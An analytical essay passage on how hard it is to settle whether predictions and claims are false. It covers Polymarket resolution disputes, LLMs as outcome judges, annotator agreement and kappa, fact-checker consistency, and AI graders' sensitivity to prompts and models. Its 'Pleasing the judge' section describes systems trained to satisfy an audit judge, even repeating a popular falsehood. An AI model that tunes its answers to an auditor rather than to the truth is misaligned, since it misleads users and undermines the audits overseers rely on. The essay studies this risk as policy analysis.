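In June 2026, a dispute arose over the word "permanent" in a prediction market, though the word had looked ordinary when the market opened. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reports that the United States and Iran had announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, but the market required a "permanent" end to hostilities. If "permanent" describes what the two governments say they intend, a voter can read the agreement and decide. If it means that the fighting never resumes, the market raises the same problem as the sea battle, because it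 has to settle while it is still open whether the fighting will resume.

People may still dispute an outcome when the event is definite and the source is named. In July 2026, two traders sued Polymarket over a market on whether Strategy, a company that holds large amounts of bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May. Polymarket had settled the market as "No". The traders point to an official filing in which Strategy disclosed selling 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May, according to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). Their complaint, which gives only one side of the case, alleges that this filing was the market's designated source, according to The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision*.

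Counting disputes also misses cases where someone clarifies the wording before a dispute arises. Polymarket can publish "additional context" while a market is running, if this doesn't change the basic intent of the question. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, traced 185,550 Polymarket questions through blockchain records and found 1,549 such clarifications by market creators, almost as many as the 1,604 disputes in the same data. Most clarifications came before anybody had proposed an outcome. So people needed to interpret the rules, or add to them, more often than the dispute rate suggests, though still in a small minority of markets.

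### How wording can matter without giving disputes away

If wording affects disputes, a good reader should be able to predict from a market's rules whether it will be disputed. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) tested this with language models in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* They gave four models the rules of 549 disputed markets and 549 undisputed ones, with twelve worked examples, and asked which markets would end in a dispute. Guessing would be right half the time. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 57 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o 40 per cent. Wen and colleagues concluded that the clarity of the rules does not seem to play a decisive role, and that disputes mostly come from conflicting reports, late confirmation and events that are still developing.

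This and the finding about reading difficulty can both be right, because disputes are rare. Take 10,000 markets with the average dispute rate, of which about 31 will end in a dispute. If the rules were one grade harder to read and the odds rose by 23 per cent, the number would be about 38. That difference matters to a company that runs hundreds of thousands of markets, but someone who predicted a dispute for every one of the harder markets would be wrong about 9,962 of them. Even among the 5 per cent of markets that Mahrous and Di Pietro's statistical model rated riskiest, only about 1.7 per cent ended in a dispute.

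The rarity of disputes is only part of the explanation, because Wen and colleagues tested equal numbers of disputed and undisputed markets. On a comparable measure, Mahrous and Di Pietro's model did much better than the language models, ranking a disputed market above an undisputed one 78 per cent of the time. But it was trained on hundreds of thousands of past markets and also used the topic, the type of source and the listing date, whereas the language models had only the rules, the dates and the twelve examples.

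A vague word causes trouble only when a borderline case comes up, and nobody reading the suit market's rules in May could have known that Zelensky would wear a borderline outfit.

### AI systems as judges of outcomes

Language models do much better when they judge a dispute that has already begun. Wen and colleagues had five models search the web and apply the rules to 259 disputed markets that had reached a final ruling. The prompt told the models to use only information from before the ruling. DeepSeek V3.1 matched 89.58 per cent of the rulings, and the other four matched between 71 and 89 per cent.

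A model can match a ruling and still be wrong. Rahman and colleagues point out that token votes like UMA's reward voters for siding with the majority, whether or not the majority has the facts right. Wen and colleagues also don't report how many rulings were "No", so it is unclear how often a model would have matched them by always answering "No".

Two other tests used ordinary markets, most of which nobody had disputed. Chainlink, which supplies data to blockchain applications and has a commercial interest in AI judges, tested a system built on GPT-4o on 1,660 outcomes from Polymarket markets with more than $100,000 of trading (*Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*). Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, gave three models the same search results for 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, and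 combined their votes, giving more weight to confident ones.

| Subject | Chainlink, Polymarket | Kota, Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | 99.7% | 92.9% |
| Politics | 84.3% | 79.4% |
| Cryptocurrency | 85.0% | 66.1% |
| All subjects | 89.3% | 83.4% |

Always answering "No" would have scored 59 per cent on Kota's questions, so 66 per cent on cryptocurrency is not impressive. The best models now available are much stronger than any of these and would probably do better.

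Sports results are easy to check partly because an official body publishes them and few words need interpreting. But the lower scores elsewhere don't all come from unclear language. Chainlink's system struggled with "Did Elon Musk tweet about Dogecoin more than 3 times in March?", which anybody could answer definitively by counting. The system had trouble finding the facts because news articles rarely count such things and the model lost track of dates.

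In Kota's study, when the three models agreed and were confident, as they were on 47 per cent of the questions, they were right 97.87 per cent of the time. But when they read one another's reasoning and could change their answers, accuracy across all the questions fell to about 76 per cent, because confident models that were wrong led the others to drop correct answers. In an audit, agreement among AI checkers is therefore weaker evidence if they have discussed the question first. Even separate answers aren't fully independent, since Llama was also wrong on 77 per cent of the questions that DeepSeek got wrong.

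### Why silence is not agreement

People may disagree about whether a prediction came true more often than a dispute rate of 0.31 per cent suggests, because challenging an outcome means risking money. Anyone who objects to a proposed outcome on Polymarket has to put up a deposit, typically $750, usually within two hours. Half of the markets in Mahrous and Di Pietro's sample each attracted less than $3,542 of trading in total. A trader with $40 at stake has little reason to risk $750 on an argument about a word, even if the proposed outcome is plainly wrong.

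The money traded fits this explanation. Among markets with a dispute record, the disputed ones accounted for 8.6 per cent of the trading, and the average disputed market had about 28 times as much trading as the average market in this group. Larger sums give people a reason to object, although a dispute may also attract more traders. A challenge doesn't always involve a disagreement about meaning, because somebody may challenge a proposal simply for coming too early.

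The markets also differ from chatbots' predictions. About 43 per cent of the sample were bets on whether a cryptocurrency would rise or fall within 15 minutes, which is not the kind of question most people ask about the future. Every market had written rules before trading began, and traders could lose money by misreading them. A chatbot's prediction normally comes with no source, no end date and no plan for awkward cases. The dispute rate is good evidence that people can write predictions that others can easily settle, but we can learn very little from it about predictions written without that aim.

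### Settling a chatbot's forecast

Suppose that in December 2026 a user asks whether to wait before selling a flat, and the chatbot replies, "House prices in Leeds should pick up next year." To make this as easy to settle as a good market question, somebody would have to turn it into something like the following:

*The average price of a home in the Leeds City Council area will rise by a larger percentage between December 2026 and December 2027 than between December 2025 and December 2026. The source is the UK House Price Index as first published for December 2027, with no adjustment for inflation. If no figure for Leeds appears by 30 April 2028, the forecast will not be scored.*

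The new version contains eleven decisions that the chatbot left open.

| What the chatbot left open | Decision | Another reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|
| Which homes | All homes, including flats | Houses only |
| Which prices | Average sale price | Average asking price |
| Where Leeds ends | The council area | The wider commuter area |
| What "pick up" means | Rise faster than the year before | Rise at all |
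| How much faster | By any amount | By at least one percentage point |
| What "next year" covers | December to December | The 2027 average against the 2026 average |
| Inflation | Ignored | Subtracted |
| Source | The official index | A mortgage lender's index |
| Later revisions | Ignored | Included |
| Missing figures | No score | Use another index |
| How strong "should" is | Treated as "will" | Treated as about 70 per cent likely |

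Suppose the official index of home prices rises by 3 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, while other prices rise by 2.5 per cent in 2027. The rewritten forecast is false, because home prices rose more slowly in 2027 than in 2026. An auditor who took "pick up" to mean "rise" would mark it true. If they also subtracted inflation, they would mark it false, because homes became slightly cheaper relative to everything else.

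Treating "should" as "will" holds the chatbot to a stronger claim than it made. But if the rewriter changes "should" to "is 70 per cent likely to", the auditor can use the outcome only to help check the system's calibration.

The timing of these decisions also matters, because an auditor who chooses the index in 2028 will already know which choice favours the company. A developer could avoid this by having a second AI system write resolution criteria for each forecast when the chatbot makes it, and store them unseen until the date arrives. Auditors using these criteria would nearly always agree. But the person selling the flat would never have read them, and may have understood "pick up" to mean only that waiting would bring a better price.

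## How often do checkers agree that a claim is false?

Auditors who judge a forecast by rules written in advance should nearly always agree, but most of what a chatbot says comes without such rules. Researchers who test the accuracy of language models often have two people check the same claims separately, and agreement ranges from about 73 per cent to almost 100 per cent. Much of the difference comes from how much the researchers settled beforehand and how they handled difficult claims.

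### Percentage agreement and kappa

Percentage agreement, the share of claims on which two checkers give the same verdict, can be high even when the checkers often disagree about which claims are false. Suppose Ana and Ben check the same 100 claims. Each marks 90 true and 10 false, and they give the same verdict on 90. Their percentage agreement is 90%, but of the 15 claims that at least one of them marked false, they both marked only 5 false.

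| | Ben says true | Ben says false |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana says true** | 85 | 5 |
| **Ana says false** | 5 | 5 |

Ana marked ten claims false, and Ben agreed on five. If a regulator fined a company over one of Ana's ten, there is an even chance the company would have avoided the fine if Ben had been the auditor.

Kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. If Ana and Ben had handed out their verdicts at random, each still marking 90 per cent of claims true, both would have said "true" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of claims and "false" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent. They would have agreed on 82 per cent by luck. Kappa compares how far they beat that figure with how far they could have beaten it:

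κ = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If Ana and Ben had each marked half the claims false, they would have agreed on 50 per cent by chance, and their 90 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.8.

Researchers often call a kappa between 0.6 and 0.8 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect", but Richard Landis and Gary Koch, the statisticians who introduced these labels in 1977, admitted that the divisions were arbitrary. Kappa is also unstable when falsehoods are rare. If Ben changed his mind about one of the five claims that only Ana had marked false, kappa would rise from 0.44 to 0.52. It is safest to look at both kappa and the raw agreement rate.

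### How well do pairs of checkers do?

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two graduate students separately judged 200 claims from the biographies that Min and colleagues had collected for FActScore, and agreed on 73 per cent. Min and colleagues had reported 88 to 96 per cent agreement among their own annotators, who all used Wikipedia. The gap is probably due to differences in the instructions and evidence.

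Another pair of annotators, in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), agreed on 77.8 per cent of 261 claims, with a kappa of 0.50. The researchers had balanced the sample, so the rate could differ for an ordinary mix of claims. Where the two annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 97 per cent of VeriScore's "supported" labels but only 65 per cent of its "unsupported" ones.

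Checkers agree more when they have a reference answer. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, collected answers from three small language models to questions that already had short correct answers. Two annotators checked 300 of the answers for errors and agreed with a kappa of 0.81. They compared each answer with the reference first and searched elsewhere only if the reference wasn't enough to decide.

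| Checkers' task | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Judge claims from biographies (*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*) | 73.0% | – |
| Label claims in a balanced sample (*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*) | 77.8% | 0.50 |
| Look for errors in answers, with a short correct answer to hand (Valjakka and colleagues) | – | 0.81 |
| Judge claims, with the deciding passage to hand (Niwa and colleagues) | 94% | – |

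These studies also differ in their subjects and checkers, so the table doesn't prove that reference answers and chosen passages cause the higher agreement. But they probably contribute to it, because each removes a decision that checkers could make differently.

### What happens to the hard cases

Researchers can also raise agreement by removing the claims that people disagree about. Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025) did this openly in *MUCH*. They collected 6,448 short answers, in four languages, to factual questions that each came with a Wikipedia page containing the answer. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then marked each of the 34,145 claims in the answers correct or incorrect. The researchers had also used a neutral label for ambiguous or irrelevant information, but dropped it because it caused most of the disagreements.

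They then kept only the answers in which the two models agreed about every claim. This left 76 per cent of the answers but only 60.8 per cent of the claims, because a long answer has more chances to contain a dispute. The answers they kept averaged 4.3 claims, and the ones they removed averaged about 8.5. Two people who checked the claims had a kappa of 0.797 on a sample from before the filtering and 0.922 on a sample from after it. The filtering had left easier claims, so the higher kappa isn't evidence that people checked more carefully.

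#### Looking for ambiguity in published benchmarks

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for the hard cases in 14 existing benchmarks. Each item has a document, a statement and a label showing whether the document supports the statement. A false statement counts as supported if the document contains the same mistake, so the results are about reading evidence, which is only part of judging truth.

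Seo and colleagues first had a language model discard statements that were ambiguous or uncheckable when read alone, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", where it's unclear what "this" refers to. The filter removed about 42 per cent of the statements. They made it strict on purpose, so that figure overstates how many were uncheckable. In samples of 100 statements from each benchmark, the filter discarded 6 from one and 85 from another. They also removed a few statements that nearly copied the document, which left 1,749.

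Four AI models then judged whether each document supported its statement. For 40 per cent of the statements, at least one model disagreed with the benchmark's label. Three AI judges checked the reasoning behind these dissenting verdicts, each for a different kind of fault. For 344 statements, a dissenting verdict passed all three checks. Two researchers from a team of five then read the model's reasoning for each of these statements and decided whether it was right and whether any point in it was debatable.

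In the first round, the two researchers agreed on only 52.4 per cent of the 344 statements. The procedure had picked out the statements most likely to cause trouble, so this figure is not an estimate of how often checkers agree in general. After reviewing many of the disagreements to catch plain mistakes, the team classed 159 statements as ambiguous (9.1 per cent of all 1,749) and 117 as mislabelled in the original benchmark (6.7 per cent). In the other 68, the model was wrong.

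| Kind of ambiguity | Share of the 159 | Example or description |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | The statement gives a person's full name and the document gives only part of it |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | An important word or sentence has more than one reasonable meaning |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | The checker has to know that H₂O is water |
| Numerical | 10.1% | The document says 1000.3 and the statement says 1000 |
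| Other | 2.5% | – |

Checkers can disagree for several reasons at once. In one case, the verdict depended on whether "Red Devils" and "United" meant the same football club. A checker who knew that Manchester United is nicknamed the Red Devils could fairly mark the statement supported, while one who didn't could fairly mark it unsupported. More knowledge would settle that case, but not one in which "1000" could be exact or rounded.

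These problems affected the ranking of AI checkers. On the original labels, MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, scored 73.4 out of 100, just ahead of OpenAI's much larger o1 with 72.7. When Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous statements, o1 scored 85.4 and MiniCheck 81.2, and MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth. The ranking excluded the four models that had helped find the errors. But two of those models came from OpenAI, and the researchers had read the models' arguments before deciding which labels were wrong, so the corrections may have favoured models that reason like o1.

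Seo and colleagues warn against applying their combined figure of about 16 per cent to the original benchmarks, because they had already filtered the statements and balanced the labels. They also didn't examine every remaining statement by hand, so no person looked at a wrong label if all four models accepted it.

#### The easy end

On short factual questions, graders almost always agree. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), an AI judge and a human annotator gave the same verdict on 98 to 100 per cent of answers, depending on the type of question. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), graders built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 98.2 per cent of 4,160 answers. Most of the disagreements involved answers that the Gemini grader had labelled "partially" or "other". The researchers excluded answers with these labels from their analysis, much as Dentan and colleagues dropped their neutral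 label.

Benchmarks can reasonably exclude questions without a clear answer, because nobody can fairly test a system on them. If a regulator exempted every claim that divided checkers, verdicts on the remaining claims would be very consistent, but companies would have a reason to prefer wording that divides checkers. If the regulator covered those claims too, some verdicts would depend on who did the checking. Anyone who cites a rate of agreement as evidence that falsity is easy to check should therefore also say how many claims were excluded.

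### Do professional fact-checkers agree?

Journalists who check politicians' statements usually have more time than benchmark annotators, and they choose their own claims. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013), the political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler argued that these journalists wrongly assume that facts are unambiguous and need no interpretation. They said fact-checkers treated statements containing several facts as if they contained one, gave verdicts on predictions, and had no sound method for selecting claims. Michelle Amazeen, a communication researcher, replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015) that Uscinski and Butler had generalised from poorly chosen examples, and that the leading American fact-checkers were highly consistent when they judged the same claims.

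Chloe Lim's *Checking How Fact-Checkers Check* (2018) compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. Both had rated only about one statement in ten, and the kappa for those was 0.52. The two organisations agreed fairly well about outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less about statements in the middle of the scale, such as those PolitiFact rates "Half True" or "Mostly False".

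In *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) compared PolitiFact with Snopes, a website best known for investigating rumours. They found 749 claims that both had checked. After allowing for minor differences in the ratings, the verdicts conflicted on only one.

That allowance probably explains much of the contrast. PolitiFact has six ratings, so it can call a claim "Mostly True" when another organisation calls it "True". Lim's kappa is low partly because of small differences like this. The choice of claims also matters, because a viral rumour that something happened is often easier to settle than a politician's summary of an economic record.

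Amazeen's reply is convincing for plain falsehoods, which fact-checkers rarely disagree about. Uscinski and Butler have a better case about the middle of the scale, where the cutoff for a literal-truth standard would have to fall. A regulator who penalised everything rated "Mostly False" or worse would need fact-checkers to agree on the difference between "Mostly False" and "Half True", which is where Lim found them least reliable. Even their agreement on other claims is not fully independent, because they can read what competitors have already published.

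### Testing AI graders against people

AI companies now measure factuality largely with AI graders, which they test by comparing them with people. SAFE, which checks claims with Google Search, was an early example. In *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Wei, Yang and colleagues compared its verdicts with the human labels that Min and colleagues had collected for about 16,000 facts. SAFE agreed with 72 per cent of the labels. The researchers then checked 100 of the disagreements with full internet access, and sided with SAFE in 76 and with the human annotators in 19.

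SAFE had an advantage because it could search the whole web, while the annotators had judged each fact against Wikipedia. Some of the 28 per cent disagreement therefore came from using different sources.

OpenAI did a similar test for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The GPT-5 system card, a document on the model's safety and performance, describes a grader that can browse the web. People who independently judged the same claims agreed with the grader 75 per cent of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did. OpenAI also reported that 4.5 per cent of claims in ChatGPT conversations were incorrect for the reasoning version of GPT-5, compared with 12.9 per cent for the older GPT-4o.

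An agreement rate of 75 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the claims the grader and the people each judged true. If each had judged nine in ten true, they would have agreed on 82 per cent by chance. If each had judged half true, 75 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.5. This uncertainty matters a lot for knowing whether 4.5 per cent of GPT-5's claims were really false, but less for comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4o, because the same grader judged both.

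Wei and colleagues and OpenAI each tested an automated grader against human verdicts, found that the two often disagreed, and concluded that the grader was usually right. They may well be correct, since a model can read far more pages about a claim than a paid annotator has time for. But in each case the organisation that built the grader also decided which side was right, and a regulator would want somebody else to do that.

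Some researchers ask only whether a grader agrees with people as often as people agree with one another. GPT-5 nano passes this test on the 200 biography claims in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*. It agreed with one graduate student on 76.5 per cent of the claims and with the other on 77 per cent, while the students agreed with each other on 73 per cent. The model is therefore a reasonable substitute for either student, but these figures don't show that any of the three was reliable.

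### Does an AI judge remove the need for judgment?

If every auditor used the same AI model with the same instructions, their verdicts would be almost perfectly consistent. To tell whether this removes interpretive judgment or just gives every auditor the same interpretation, one would have to check whether the verdicts change with different instructions or a different model.

Valjakka and colleagues varied the judge's instructions. In one prompt, they told the judge to reject an answer if it contained anything that the short reference answer didn't support. In another, they told it to reject an answer only if it contradicted the reference or contained a specific falsehood. Suppose the reference answer to a question about Australia's capital is "Canberra", and a chatbot replies, "Canberra, which lies inland." Under the stricter prompt, the judge would reject this reply because the reference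 doesn't mention the location, even though the reply is true.

Changing only the rule about what counts against an answer greatly affected how well GPT-5.4 agreed with human annotation. A human annotator found errors in 153 of 300 answers written by one of the small models. With the stricter prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected 297 of the 300, and its kappa with the annotator was 0.02. With the less strict prompt, its kappa was 0.62. On the other two small models' answers, switching from the stricter prompt to the less strict one raised its kappa from 0.31 to 0.78 and from 0.24 to 0.77.

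Different models also applied the same instructions differently. With the stricter prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected almost all of the 300 answers, while Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 163, apparently because it applied the instruction less literally. A regulator who published the prompt without naming the model would leave much of the standard unspecified.

Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026) found a similar split among judges in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, a study of 11,943 claims for which Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited a YouTube video. Three AI judges decided whether the video's transcript, title and description supported the claim. Like Seo and colleagues, the researchers tested whether claims were supported, not whether they were true. On general-knowledge questions, Gemini 3 Flash found 6 per cent of the claims unsupported, Grok 4.1 Fast 6.5 per cent, and GPT-5.2 18.7 per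 cent.

GPT-5.2 considered most of the claims it rejected to be overstated, meaning that they exaggerated how certain or general the video's point was. For example, a video might say that stretching often helps with back pain, and the answer might say that stretching helps. Two judges could read the transcript correctly and still disagree about that claim, because one is stricter about the missing "often". One human annotator checked 102 claims and accepted 12 that GPT-5.2 had rejected. GPT-5.2 agreed much better with a second annotator, who checked different claims.

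All three judges gave the same verdict on 85 per cent of the general-knowledge claims. But judges who accepted claims at random, at the same rates as these three, would all have agreed about 72 per cent of the time, so the equivalent of kappa for the three is about 0.47, close to Ana and Ben's.

Verdicts also depended on the evidence provided. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello took about a thousand claims, half of which Gemini 3 Flash had accepted on the text alone. When they gave the model the videos, it accepted 63 per cent.

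#### Where models and people both hesitate

Models tend to disagree about the same cases that people do. The best evidence comes from political texts rather than fact-checking. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had three doctoral students and 13 language models apply the same written rules to texts from 14 published studies, for example to decide whether a passage was negative campaigning. In the seven tasks where the students were more consistent, the models agreed with one student's label 89 per cent of the time when the other two students agreed with each other, and 66 per cent of the time when they disagreed.

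Nakamura and colleagues then rewrote the rules for one task, adding clearer definitions and guidance on mixed cases. Agreement among the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64 on a measure similar to kappa. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the students, though two weak ones did worse. The improvement came from decisions the researchers wrote into the rules, not from anything new the students or models had learned about the texts.

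The same seems to be true of checking claims against documents, judging by the ambiguous statements that Seo and colleagues set aside. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed on 85 per cent of the clear statements and 69 per cent of the ambiguous ones. When the ambiguity was in the language, o1 marked 81 per cent of the statements as supported and Claude marked 51 per cent. o1's figure dropped to 55 per cent after Seo and colleagues added nine worked examples to the prompt, which in effect told it how to interpret ambiguous sentences.

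So an AI judge can fix one reading and apply it to millions of claims. Companies would know what to expect, and anybody could test the standard by running the judge. Comparing several judges could also show which claims are open to interpretation, and a claim they disagree on probably deserves a person's attention. But agreement between auditors who all use one model is no evidence that the reading is right. Adding more models helps less than it seems to when they make the same mistakes, as the models in Kota's tests on prediction markets often did.

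#### Pleasing the judge

A regulator can penalise only the statements that its judge rejects, whether or not they are false. If each penalty costs a company money, the company has a reason to train its system to say things the judge accepts. These will usually be true, because a competent judge accepts most truths and rejects most falsehoods. But when the judge is wrong, the system is still trained to match its verdicts. With a judge like GPT-5.4 under the stricter prompt, systems would learn to leave out true details, and with one that is strict about overstatement, they would learn to add "often" and "may". Strictly speaking, a good audit result shows only that the judge finds a system credible.

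The worst cases would be false beliefs that nearly everybody holds and badly wants to keep. Suppose 95 per cent of people believe something comforting, almost every AI system repeats it, and one company's system correctly says it is false. An auditor who shares the belief will mark the true statement false. The negligence test that Evans and colleagues propose would offer little protection, because evaluators would compare the system with its competitors, which would all give the accepted answer. The company could then meet the standard by training its system to repeat the falsehood. To keep the system consistent, it might also have to train it to deny other facts that conflict with the belief.

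A panel of people could share the belief too, but it may contain a dissenter, while copies of one model will nearly always give the same verdict. A regulator could reduce this danger by letting companies appeal with new evidence, and by having people check a random sample of the claims the AI has judged without first seeing its verdicts. The people hearing an appeal would need to be willing to find that a popular belief is false.
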